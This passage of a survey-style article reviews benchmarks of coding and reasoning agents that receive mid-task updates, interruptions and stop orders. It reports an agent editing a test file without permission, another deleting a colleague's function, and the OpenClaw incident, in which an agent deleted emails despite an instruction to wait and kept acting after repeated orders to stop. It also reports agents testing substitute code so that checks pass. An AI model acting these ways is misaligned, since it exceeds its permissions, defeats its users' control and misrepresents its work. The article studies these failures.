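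Coding agents give the opposite result. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the strongest systems lost the most when the change came late.

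## Continuing one run with and without the change: code repair

In the SWE-Shift benchmark, a coding agent starts to repair a program, and the harness saves the state of the run partway through. The saved state includes the conversation, the agent's actions, the project's files, the available tools and the settings. The harness then restores this state twice. One copy, which Huang and colleagues call Clean, continues as before. The other, which they call Shifted, receives an authorised update, such as a new demand from a reviewer.

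The verifier judges Clean by the original request and Shifted by whatever applies after the update.

One scenario concerns a function in the scikit-learn library that lists the installed versions of related packages. The original request is to add a package called joblib to the list. After the agent has planned its edit but before it makes it, a second reviewer asks for joblib to come directly after scikit-learn, with the rest of the order unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol passed Clean. It failed Shifted because, although it read the feedback and put joblib in the right place, it also edited a test file that it had no permission to change.

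### Building the scenarios

The 120 scenarios start from 23 saved versions of 17 software projects. Half of the scenarios come from SWE-bench Verified and the rest from two similar collections that cover more programming languages. Huang and colleagues sort the changes into 12 families of ten scenarios each. In three families, the user reveals a requirement, corrects the agent or revises the goal. In seven, the code or the agent's surroundings change, for example when a colleague edits a file or a tool's interface changes. In the last two, the agent receives evidence that is out of date or belongs to a different session.

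The researchers ran each scenario with the update at each of nine positions, which made 1,080 pairs of continuations per system. They tested 17 systems, each a model with its harness. OpenAI's models ran in the Codex app and Anthropic's in Claude Code, while the open-weight models ran on local servers.

Besides requiring that ignoring the update fails and that a valid recovery passes, the researchers set these main conditions for admitting a scenario:

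- The original code fails the task's tests, and a reference repair passes every Clean check.
- The continuation that ignores the update passes Clean. In Shifted it fails either the task checks or the preservation checks, which test whether other valid work and behavior survive.
- The valid recovery uses only the tools the agent has, and a second solution that behaves differently also passes.
- Deliberately faulty repairs fail.
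- Restoring the saved state repeatedly gives the same result.

The second valid solution is a useful precaution because a verifier that accepted only the reference repair would count an unusual but correct answer as a failure to adapt. These checks show only that the updated task is solvable, not that it is as easy as the original.

### Clean, Shifted, paired success and retention

For one pair, let C be 1 if the Clean continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let S be the same for the Shifted one. Huang and colleagues report four measures:

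- **Clean success** is the average of C.
- **Shifted success** is the average of S.
- **Paired success** is the share of pairs in which both continuations succeed, so that C · S = 1. A pair also counts if the agent had correctly finished the task before the update was due.
- **Conditional retention** is the sum of C · S divided by the sum of C. It gives the share of Clean successes that also succeed in Shifted, without any credit for finishing early.

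All four are weighted averages in which each family counts equally. The table gives six of the 17 systems, in per cent.

| System | Clean | Shifted | Paired success | Conditional retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35 | 24.79 | 20.34 | 30.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01 | 18.33 | 16.88 | 26.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76 | 16.09 | 14.78 | 26.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22 | 12.56 | 11.30 | 23.94 |
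| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50 | 7.97 | 7.10 | 34.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 6.02 |
| Range of all 17 | 10.71–67.35 | 1.16–24.79 | 0.90–20.34 | 6.02–34.63 |

Every system did worse with the update. GPT-6 Astra had the best Clean score but kept fewer than a third of its Clean successes. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest retention, but it solved far fewer tasks in the Clean condition, probably the easier ones. Its retention was therefore measured on a different set of pairs from Astra's and doesn't show that it handles changes best.

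These totals mix instruction changes with changes to the workspace. The three families in which the user reveals, corrects or revises something carry only a quarter of the weight. An agent could get Astra's Shifted score of 24.79% by handling nearly every instruction change and no other kind, or by handling no instruction changes at all. The results for separate families show that Astra did neither, but the total still doesn't measure how well an agent follows changed instructions.

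### What the two branches have to pass

Astra's success rate fell by 42.56 percentage points after one update, possibly in part because Shifted has more checks to pass. The agent must look at the current state after the update and before its first edit, then look again after its last edit. Some scenarios also require recovery steps in a fixed order. An agent that made the right edit without looking first would fail Shifted but would not be penalized for this in Clean.

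Huang and colleagues published 24 cases in detail, all with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol passed 11 cases in Clean but only 4 of the same 11 in Shifted. The other seven all failed the preservation checks, which also exist in Clean, so removing the extra checks in Shifted would not have changed any of these results.

The preservation checks matter much more. At least five of the seven lost cases passed the task checks in Shifted, so a tester who used only the task checks would have counted at least nine of the 11 successes as retained. Some of the preservation failures are serious. In one, the agent deleted a shared function that a colleague had just added, and all 39 original tests still passed. The joblib failure is easier to forgive, since many reviewers would welcome an extra test. The Shifted score therefore depends heavily on how strictly the tester defines permitted edits.

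Losses were much smaller on a benchmark with looser scoring. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, had a simulated user insert faulty code near where the agent was working, along with a message about it. They ran nine models three times per condition on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and scored the results with the ordinary tests. Success fell by an average of 7.7 points (range 1.3 to 16.5). If a task counts as solved when at least two of the three runs succeed, the models still solved between 60.8% and 96.0% of the tasks they had solved without the faulty code.

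The two tests also differ in how the agent should treat the change. The user's edit in that test is wrong, so the agent can delete it and carry on with the original repair. In SWE-Shift, the update is authorised and the agent has to build on it. Tan and colleagues also tried edits that neither broke nor solved the task, and average success across seven models changed by only 0.1 points. A mid-task edit therefore does little damage by itself, at least in ordinary code repair, so much of the drop in SWE-Shift probably comes from the work the agent has to do to follow the update.

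The updated task may also be harder than the original. In one goal revision, the first request is to make a documentation-collecting tool include inherited attributes. The revised request also requires the tool to read each module only once per call and to prefer the nearest class when two define the same attribute. An agent that knew all this from the start might fail as well, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed this case in both branches. Like InterruptBench, SWE-Shift lacks a run with the update in place from the start, so its drop combines the difficulty of the new task with the difficulty of changing course.

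### How much could be chance

The two branches start from the same saved state, but the benchmark does not control the model's randomness after that. Two continuations can therefore differ even if neither receives an update, so when the Clean branch succeeds and the Shifted branch fails, the difference may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limits.

Suppose Astra had a 67% chance of success in every case. If the harness ran the unchanged continuation a second time, about a third of the cases that succeeded the first time would fail and look "lost", although nothing had changed.

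In practice, cases differ in difficulty, which makes repeats more likely. If p is the chance of success from a given saved point, then

expected share of successes that repeat = average of p² / average of p.

If half the cases had a 94% chance of being solved and the other half 40%, the average would still be 67%, but 78% of successes would repeat. If the agent always solved 67% of cases and never solved the others, every success would repeat. The 67% repeat rate in the first example is therefore the lowest possible for that average, provided the two continuations are independent after the saved point.

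Real coding agents fall somewhere in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With one of the harnesses, Devstral-2 succeeded in 63.5% of runs and would solve an estimated 49.1% of the tasks in all of five attempts. At least 77% of its successes would therefore repeat in a second run (49.1 / 63.5). Those runs started from the beginning. Continuations from a saved point share their first steps, so their outcomes probably agree more often.

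Huang and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero for the open-weight systems, which is meant to make a model pick the likeliest next word every time. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied from run to run at that setting.

Chance can't explain the overall drop, however. Astra's four figures are enough to work out how its pairs divide, in per cent of all pairs:

| | Shifted succeeds | Shifted fails | Total |
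|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean succeeds** | 20.34 | 47.01 | 67.35 |
| **Clean fails** | 4.45 | 28.20 | 32.65 |
| **Total** | 24.79 | 75.21 | 100 |

Pairs that succeed only in Clean are more than ten times as common as pairs that succeed only in Shifted. If the update had no effect, the two kinds should be about equally common. The overall scores are also fairly stable. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. SWE-Shift reuses 23 starting points, so its scores may vary more than that, but hardly by 43 points. Luck could conceivably explain the smallest drop, from 10.71% to 4.12% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, but not a drop in all 17 systems.

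Chance does distort the retention figure and the reading of single pairs. An unchanged rerun would also have fallen short of 100%, so the gap between 100% and Astra's 30.20% is not all due to the update. It is also impossible to tell which lost pairs failed because of the update. *RippleCP* (2026), which compares branches of coding runs with and without a saved backup, warns that the difference within a pair can change sign when the pair runs again, so its protocol repeats unstable pairs.

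### A second unchanged branch

The remedy is to restore the saved state a third time and let the run continue without the update. Conditional retention should then be compared with r, the share of Clean successes that this extra branch repeats, rather than with 100%. For Astra, the gap attributable to the update would be 47 points if r were 77%, and 65 points if r were 95%.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a control of this kind in a different test. A model looks at an agent's failed run in a simulated shop's back office and proposes one replacement action. The harness restores the state just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, which the paper calls a paired placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so recoveries that would have happened anyway are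 not counted in favor of the proposed action.

In their preparations, Canale and Soulis took 65 successful runs, restored each to the point before its first irreversible action, and continued it five times with the agent's own action. Twenty-four of the 65 failed in at least two of the five continuations. The study used small models and office tasks, so we can infer little about Astra from this rate, but a single Clean success is weak evidence that an agent can reliably finish.

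One extra branch per case gives a usable average effect over many cases. To measure the effect in an individual case, the tester needs several continuations with the change and several without it. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which describes a method for training coding agents on branched runs, likewise notes that one pair of random continuations in its own examples can't establish what a single action caused.

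In *RippleCP*, saving the state took only about four seconds on average, and restoring it took ten. The model calls are more expensive. SWE-Shift allows each continuation a million tokens, so one more branch for all 1,080 pairs could use over a billion tokens per system. A tester could instead run the extra branch on a random sample of the pairs. The sample should include Clean failures as well as successes, because otherwise it would miss cases where an agent succeeds the second time by luck.

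### Why late changes hurt some agents and not others

Huang and colleagues compared paired success at the three latest positions with that at the three earliest. The table gives this difference and the average over all nine positions for each of the seven systems whose figures they report in the text.

| System | Average paired success (%) | Late minus early (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.34 | −20.05 |
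| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16.88 | −15.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.78 | −11.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.30 | −12.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.60 | +1.60 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.10 | +2.20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.30 | +2.97 |

Late updates reduced the performance of the four strongest systems the most. Astra's figures are consistent with a fall from about 30% to about 10%. By contrast, the strongest model in the web tests by Zou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, did better when the message came later.

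A system that averages 5% or 7% on SWE-Shift has little room to fall, so only the strong systems can lose 12 points or more. This explains the lack of losses at the bottom of the table, but not why the systems at the top lose so much.

"Late" also means different things in the two benchmarks. Zou and colleagues time an update by the share of the agent's own recorded run that has passed. SWE-Shift times it by a reference solution, counting only the steps before the first one that depends on the update. If there are 20 such steps, the earliest update comes after the agent's second action and the latest after its 18th. An agent that needs 60 actions would then be less than a third of the way through, while a quick one might have finished most of its edits. Late updates could hurt strong systems more simply because those systems have done more work by then, though Huang and colleagues don't report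 how far each system had got.

The scoring could add to this. A quick agent may have changed the code so much that the update no longer applies. That pair still counts in the average, and it scores zero unless the verifier confirms either success in both branches or a correct early finish. Paired success also requires the Clean branch to succeed, and Huang and colleagues don't report Clean success by position. If Astra's Clean continuations did worse from late saved points, its paired score would fall even if it handled late updates just as well as early ones. Zou and colleagues count only whether the interrupted run succeeds.

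The tasks also differ. Zou and colleagues describe their messages as adding information without invalidating earlier progress, and much of an agent's navigation does remain useful, although the outdated starting point in the Randyland example is an exception. Their timing test also seems to have used additions, since Opus solved 23 tasks in it without the message, close to its total in the addition experiment. An addition often leaves earlier work intact, whereas an update to a half-finished repair can make both the agent's plan and its edits wrong.

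A third study supports the idea that timing matters more for some messages than for others. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from a request and supplied it later, at 10% to 90% of the number of actions the model usually needed with the full request. They reason that the value of a late message is limited by how much of the agent's work already depends on the missing detail:

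V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − c(t)).

Here V(t) is the value of the information at time t, V(0) is its value at the start, and c(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on it. If half of those actions depend on the information, it can have at most half its starting value.

The table gives some of their results. The scores are the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

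| What was missing | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (tool-use tasks) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| The data to use (tool-use tasks) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| A constraint (code repair) | 0.56 | 0.81 | not given | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Supplying a missing goal barely helped by the halfway point of a run, while supplying a missing constraint in code repair still helped 90% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues state in their summary that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none, but their result for constraints contradicts this. Some of their groups contain only a handful of tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

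These results make it plausible that late changes do more harm when more of the work depends on the old request, and both benchmarks could fit that pattern. They don't explain why a late message helped Opus 4.5, because under the formula a message is never worth more later than at the start. The most likely reason is still that the web harness seems to allow extra actions after a late message, but nobody has tested this. It is also unclear how much of the strong coding systems' loss comes from updates that no longer applied or from weaker Clean continuations. Huang and colleagues could narrow this down by publishing Clean and Shifted success at each position and the number of pairs in which the agent had already edited the affected code.

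## Interrupting a model while it reasons

The web and coding tests described so far deliver the user's message between two actions, after the harness has carried out the tool call in one response and before the model begins the next. But a reasoning model can take minutes to produce a single response. Wu and colleagues report an average of more than six minutes per programming problem for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model. If the user writes during that time, the harness can hold the message until the response ends, or it can cut the response off and insert the message into the unfinished reasoning. Coding agents mostly hold the message. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of inserting it.

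### How coding agents deliver a message

Agent makers use the word "turn" for everything an agent does in response to one request. A turn may include dozens of model responses and tool calls. GitHub's documentation for developers who build on its Copilot agent describes two ways to send a message during a turn. With "steering", the harness adds the message to the conversation before its next request to the model. With "queueing", it holds the message until the turn ends and then starts a new turn. A steering message that arrives too late for the current turn joins the queue.

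Other agents offer much the same choice with different defaults. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, pressing Enter adds the message to the current turn and pressing Tab queues it for the next. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a message sent with Enter reaches the model as soon as the running tool calls finish. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* announced a switch from queueing to steering so that the agent would act on feedback sooner. GitHub's developer kit queues messages by default, while the command-line version of Copilot treats every message as steering and, according to GitHub, has no separate queue.

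Even with steering, an action based on the old request can go ahead. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes how an open-source personal agent handles a response with several sequential tool calls. The harness starts the first call without checking for new messages. It checks before each later call, skips the rest if a message is waiting, and reports the skipped calls to the model. Calls that run in parallel all go ahead. If the hotel guest asks for the airport area while the model is reasoning about a booking in the old town, the old-town booking can go through before the message reaches the model.

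A tester should therefore log when the user sent the message, when the model received it and when each action started. Only actions the model chose after receiving the message are evidence of how it responds to the message. The log is also a more reliable record of this timing than the product's documentation. *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user's post, reports that "steered" messages in the Codex app took effect only after the turn had finished.

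### Cutting the reasoning at a set point

Wu and colleagues needed models whose reasoning they could read and edit. A model M normally takes a question q and produces reasoning r, which is T tokens long, followed by an answer a. The researchers recorded the full reasoning, kept the first part of it and added an interruption i:

M(q) → r₍:X₎

M(q, r₍:X₎, i) → (r′, a′).

Here r₍:X₎ is the first X·T tokens of the reasoning, r′ is any reasoning after the interruption, and a′ is the new answer. They cut at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of each recording, and measured accuracy and length after the cut:

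A_i(X) = Pr[a′ = a* | X, i]

L_i(X) = |r′| + |a′|,

where a* is the correct answer and the bars stand for length in tokens. Suppose the full reasoning takes 1,000 tokens and the answer 100. After a cut at 30%, an uninterrupted model would write another 800 tokens. If it writes 150 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer after a request to hurry, L is 250.

The questions came from GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The researchers mainly tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, and also tested GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 models and Nemotron-3-Nano. AIME has few questions, so they ran each one 16 times.

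### Forcing an immediate answer

The harness carries out a hard interrupt by closing the reasoning section. In a stricter version, it also writes the start of the answer, such as the opening of a code block.

The models were generally more accurate the later their reasoning was cut off, and the exceptions were small. Magistral, for example, did slightly better on programming problems when cut off late than when it finished normally. On AIME, cuts made almost no difference on the questions that needed the least reasoning. They also made little difference on those that needed the most, which the models usually got wrong even without a cut.

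Models sometimes kept reasoning in their answers after the reasoning section was closed, which Wu and colleagues call "reasoning leakage". After early cuts on AIME and LiveCodeBench, this made some answers up to ten times as long as usual. The stricter version shortened mathematical answers but made them less accurate. It had little effect on programs, because the models could still reason in code comments. One published program contains a long series of comments in which the model proposes and rejects conditions and writes that it is stuck.

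Because of leakage, a model does some of its work after the cut, so accuracy at a 30% cut is not the accuracy it achieves with 30% of its reasoning. A tester has to report L as well as A. The verifier also needs a rule for which answer to score when a model changes its answer. When the researchers forced Qwen3-1.7B to give a person's age, it answered 12, then added a step-by-step explanation that arrived at 24, the correct age.

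### Asking the model to hurry

The soft interrupt lets the model keep reasoning. The harness inserts a sentence, written as if by the model, to the effect that the user wants an answer as soon as possible and the model will finish promptly.

Qwen3 and GPT-OSS usually wrote less after the request, while the length of Magistral's output changed little. A request at the 90% point sometimes made the output longer, because the model spent more tokens discussing the request than it had left to write. Accuracy stayed about the same on the easier mathematics but fell by up to 30% on the harder tasks.

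Wu and colleagues attribute most of this loss to "panic", in which the model stops reasoning almost at once. They count a run as panic if the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context space. Among the three main models, panic was most common in GPT-OSS-20B.

| Point of interruption | Panic rate on AIME | Panic rate on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
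| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Halving the threshold lowers the highest AIME rate only from 30.5% to 30.0%, so nearly all of these runs ended very abruptly. People who labelled 50 runs agreed with the rule on 90% of them.

Losing even a little reasoning may be enough to make a model answer wrongly. In one example, GPT-OSS had to find the chance that someone won a lottery's grand prize, given that they had won some prize. It had counted 115 winning draws, one of which wins the grand prize, and was checking the count when the request arrived. It stopped checking and wrote the right fraction, (1/210) ÷ (115/210), but simplified it to 1/105 instead of 1/115.

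The study gives two figures for the share of the damage due to panic. Its opening summary attributes over 90% of the new errors after an interruption at 30% to panic, while the results section attributes up to 80% of the lost performance to it. New errors and net performance loss are different quantities, and the study doesn't reconcile the two figures. Panic rates also vary greatly between models. Qwen3-8B panicked in 3.8% of AIME runs interrupted at 30%. Larger models don't necessarily panic less often, since GPT-OSS-120B had an overall rate of 52.8%, compared with 30.7% for the 20B version.

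"Panic" is a loaded word for stopping reasoning at once, because the models may have been obeying the system prompt, which told them to answer as soon as possible if the user interrupted. Whether the lower accuracy is a fault depends on how much time the user has. A test that tells a model to hurry should state a deadline, such as two minutes, and compare the answer with the best one the model can produce in that time.

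### Correcting the question

For the third kind of interruption, GPT-5 altered each question and then wrote an update that changed it back. Tack and colleagues also construct their examples backward in this way. The researchers checked every example and accepted over 80% without edits. One altered question asks for the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 and a third side whose length is a prime number. The answer is 22. The update changes the two sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third and asks for the greatest perimeter, so the answer becomes 31.

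The design includes both comparison runs that a tester needs. In one, which InterruptBench lacks, the model has the full request from the start. The corrected question is the original one, so the model's ordinary accuracy serves as this comparison. In the other, the researchers gave the models the altered questions without the update and marked their responses against the original answers. Accuracy was close to zero, so the models could hardly pass by ignoring the update or by remembering a public answer key.

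Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update was inserted mid-reasoning, and later updates generally caused larger drops. The models were free to reason for longer afterward, so a lack of space doesn't explain the loss. The loss was worse for small models, with Qwen3-1.7B losing up to 75% of its accuracy even on the easier mathematics, where the 8B and 32B versions coped well with guidance.

Wu and colleagues call the most common failure "self-doubt": the model questions whether the update is right and continues with its original reasoning. In one programming problem, the update corrects the range of possible scores from 0–y to 1–y. The model repeats the correction, notes that it conflicts with the original statement, and goes back and forth between the two. The system prompt included an instruction to expect such updates and use them.

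Self-doubt appeared in roughly 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% point, though not for every model, since GPT-OSS showed very little of it. GPT-5 assigned the labels, and people agreed with it on 88% of a sample of 50. Because GPT-5 labelled only failed runs, we can't compare them with the rate of doubt in successful runs. This makes it hard to tell how often doubt caused the failure and how often the model expressed doubt and then made an unrelated mistake.

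An example in the study's appendix pairs a question about an octagon, with the correct answer 371, with reasoning about a different question, on coloring the sides of four unit squares. The model expresses doubt about the update at length and arrives at 82, which is correct for the squares question. This looks like a mix-up in preparing the example, but it means that in the published "failure" the model doubted the update and then answered correctly.

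### A sentence that makes the update believable

Wu and colleagues also tried adding a few sentences around the update, again in the model's own voice, stating that the model has verified that the update comes from the user and must now revise its reasoning. This "prompt guidance", as they call it, removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, though Qwen3 remained fragile on those two. A paraphrase of the guidance worked about as well.

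Guided models usually built on their earlier reasoning instead of starting over. A model that started over after being interrupted 90% of the way through its reasoning would use about 190% of the original length in total. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110%, and its accuracy was the same no matter when the update came.

The guidance worked, but that doesn't prove the models had doubted where the update came from. The added text also ends by announcing the updated reasoning, which prompts the model to start reasoning again whatever it believed before. A harness that adds such a sentence must first check who sent the update, because the same words could make a model accept a false update from someone else.

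### From one response to an agent with tools

Much of the 60% loss may come from where the update appears. In the main tests, it appears inside text that the model treats as its own reasoning, and only a tag marks it. When the researchers closed the reasoning and sent the update as an ordinary user message, accuracy was higher than with the bare tag, though slightly lower than with guidance. Coding agents deliver messages in roughly this way, so they probably wouldn't show a loss of the same size.

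The effect of reasoning that the model has already written may carry over to agents, whose earlier reasoning can also rest on a detail that the user has since changed. Wu and colleagues expect the same mechanisms to appear in agents with tools, but they didn't test this. Each of their tasks was a single response with no tools, so the model had nothing to undo. An agent could accept an update completely and still leave the old starting point in a web form, as in the Randyland example.

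The choice of models was also limited, because closed models' programming interfaces gave the researchers no way to interrupt and edit the reasoning. Instead, they turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thoughts as part of its answer. All three failures appeared, but the model performed much worse in this form, so the result is weak evidence of how it reasons normally.

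### Orders to stop

After an order to stop, what counts is whether the agent does anything more, not whether it answers correctly.

Agent makers give such orders a separate route. In OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the command `turn/steer` adds a message to the current turn, while `turn/interrupt` requests its cancellation. Anthropic explains that the Escape key in Claude Code cancels the running tool call. Claude Code then sends any queued messages, so the agent can immediately start other work. OpenClaw warns that a request to stop in ordinary language doesn't confirm that the run has stopped. Its `/stop` command uses the cancellation route and reports the outcome.

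In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting them anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots. At 6:01 p.m. she wrote "Do not do that", a minute later "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands until she reached the computer it was running on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted.

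Yue said the agent started because her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older conversation with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This seems to conflict with her explanation, although a model's account of its own past behavior is weak evidence.

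Neither account explains why her orders to stop failed. The model may have received them and carried on, or the harness may have held them back. One of the agent's commands also contained a comment about looping until everything old was gone, and a loop inside a single command could have kept running without further decisions by the model. OpenClaw's current rules for stopping are newer than the incident, so they don't show why the orders failed.

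A test could tell these explanations apart. The tester would give the order while the model is reasoning, while a long command is running, and just after a compaction, using both an ordinary message and the stop control at each point. For each trial, the tester would log when the model received the order, which tool calls started after that, and what changed in the environment. If emails disappear before the model has received the order, the harness needs fixing. If the model issues another delete command after receiving the order, it has failed to obey.

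## Changing requirements over a whole coding session

A developer may work with a coding agent for hours and send a dozen messages, most of them about code the agent has just written. A test that injects a single message can't show how an agent handles such a session. Even in the seven-message conversations of Tack and colleagues, the messages follow a fixed schedule, whatever the agent does.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a session on Excalidraw, a drawing program. The user first asks for a menu for "growing" a connected shape from a selected one. Later the user asks for the connecting arrow to reroute when either shape moves, then for a way to convert shapes without losing their text or arrows, and then for blur and clipping effects. The user has no reason to ask for rerouting if the arrow already does it correctly, but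 will probably complain before asking for anything else if the arrow stays where it was. In the sixth stage, the agent has to add clipping without breaking the five earlier features.

### Everything at once, or one request at a time

The FeatureLoop benchmark has 61 such tasks from 34 software projects, each with two to eight stages. At each later stage, the user adds requirements but never revises or retracts earlier ones.

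Feng and colleagues ran 12 models on every task in three ways, always with Claude Code as the harness:

- **Upfront.** The user gives the complete specification in the first message, and the agent gets one response, which can include any number of tool calls.
- **Progressive.** The user makes one request per stage, skipping anything that already works. The agent gets one response to each request, and the user never mentions faults.
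- **Progressive with problem reports.** If a requirement fails after a response, the user describes up to two visible problems. The agent can revise its work twice per stage before the next request.

All three versions start from the same code and end with the same requirements and tests. To pass, the agent must meet every requirement and keep the project's original functions working. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

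| Model | Upfront | Progressive | With problem reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| All 12 models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 |

Every model did better when the requirements arrived gradually, but the progressive version also gives the agent more turns to work in, so the result doesn't show that delay itself helps. Agents used an average of 12.1 million tokens per run in the progressive version and 6.9 million in the upfront version. In the upfront version, an agent that stops too early also gets no second chance. A fairer comparison would give the full specification first and then send neutral messages, like the confirmations that Zhang and colleagues used for IntentFlux. Without that comparison, we know only that any harm from the delay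 was smaller than the benefit of working in several steps.

The problem reports clearly helped. Agents passed 469 of 732 runs when reports were available and 378 of 732 when they were not. With reports available, they passed all 369 runs in which they received none, about as many as they passed when there were no reports. The gain came from the other 363 runs, in which agents received at least one report and passed 100. But a report also gives the agent another attempt, so a message that only asked it to check its work might have produced part of the gain.

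The results for individual tasks are much less reliable. In 119 cases, a model failed a task in the progressive version and passed it when reports were available, but in 57 of these the successful run contained no report. The two versions were effectively the same in those 57 cases, so the different outcome was due to chance.

### New work that breaks old work

Agents implemented the latest request in their first response in 77.3% of cases where it contained information they couldn't have known earlier. In about a tenth of these successes, some other requirement was still unmet. Agents also broke 11.4% of the requirements that had been met at one stage and were checked again later.

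Grok 4.6 failed this way on NextChat, a chat application. It repaired the first stage after a report, but in the second it introduced an error that stopped the program from running properly. It then added features for four more stages without fixing the error, and ended with one of six requirements met.

Feng and colleagues emphasise that only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within two revisions. This figure depends heavily on nine TypeScript tasks, which account for 354 of the 733 failed stages but only 14 of the 113 repairs. In the other tasks, agents repaired 26% of failed stages. A stage counts as failed until everything requested so far works, so one early fault can make several stages fail.

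In 198 of 263 failed runs, agents either didn't try the feature as a user would or tested a substitute, such as a helper function that the program didn't use. Their own tests could then pass even though the user's problem remained.

### A user who reads the code

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, found the opposite effect. The strongest agents solved about half as many tasks in a session as they did from a single request. The researchers took 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks that normally state every requirement at the start, and had a language model play the user. They based this user on the most common type of developer in SWE-chat, who keeps the same goal but corrects many details.

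The simulated user knows the full task but not the tests. It can read the agent's files but can't edit them, unlike the user in Tan and colleagues' *SWE-Touch*. Its instructions amount to the following procedure:

1. Open with a short, vague request and approve any reasonable plan.
2. When the agent has written some code, inspect it.
3. Raise one problem at a time, giving the exact name or format required, and wait for the next version.
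4. Leave anything the task doesn't specify to the agent.
5. Before approving the work, check that no visible part of the task is missing.

The original tests and grading criteria decide whether the final code passes. The user's approval doesn't count.

The researchers tried this user with two models, Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5. They also tried a neutral user, who provides the requirements when the agent asks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with one run per task in each column.

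| Agent | Single request | Neutral user | Demanding user (Opus 4.7) | Demanding user (GPT 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

The user's demanding manner explains little of the loss, because Opus 4.8 had already lost 21 points with the neutral user. In the one published conversation with that user, the first message seems to contain a full specification, so the user revealing requirements slowly may not explain most of the loss either.

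Part of the gap comes from requirements that the user never mentioned. GPT 5.5 labelled the causes of failure in the demanding-user sessions, and about 12% of its labels were for such requirements. In one task, the user asked for a function that checks a web address against a list of permitted sites. The tests also called the function without a list, which the user had never said should work. If 12% of Opus 4.8's 110 failures were caused only by unmentioned requirements, its average with the demanding user would rise from 26.7% to about 35% without them, still far below 50.7%.

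About a third of the labels were for requirements that the user had stated and the agent had forgotten. For example, a user of Kombu, a messaging library, asked for a notification whenever a consumer (a program that receives messages) was cancelled. Later the user asked for a way to promote one consumer over another, with the same notification for the one that lost its place. The agent added the promotion but left out the notification. Another third of the labels were for ordinary programming mistakes.

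Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could state the remaining requirements. That is a failure to work with the user, but it isn't evidence of how Kimi would have handled those requirements.

The choice of simulator also affected which agent came first. GPT 5.5 solved two more tasks than Opus 4.8 when Opus 4.7 played the user, but five fewer when GPT 5.5 did. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that GPT 5.5's more thorough reviews improve the final code, but only two of the five agents did better with GPT 5.5 as the user. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) also found that the best of five models depended on how users specified and developed their requests.

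### A user rebuilt from a recorded session

For *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead built tasks from real conversations. They converted 109 of 11,260 recorded coding sessions, and 48 of the 109 came from SWE-chat.

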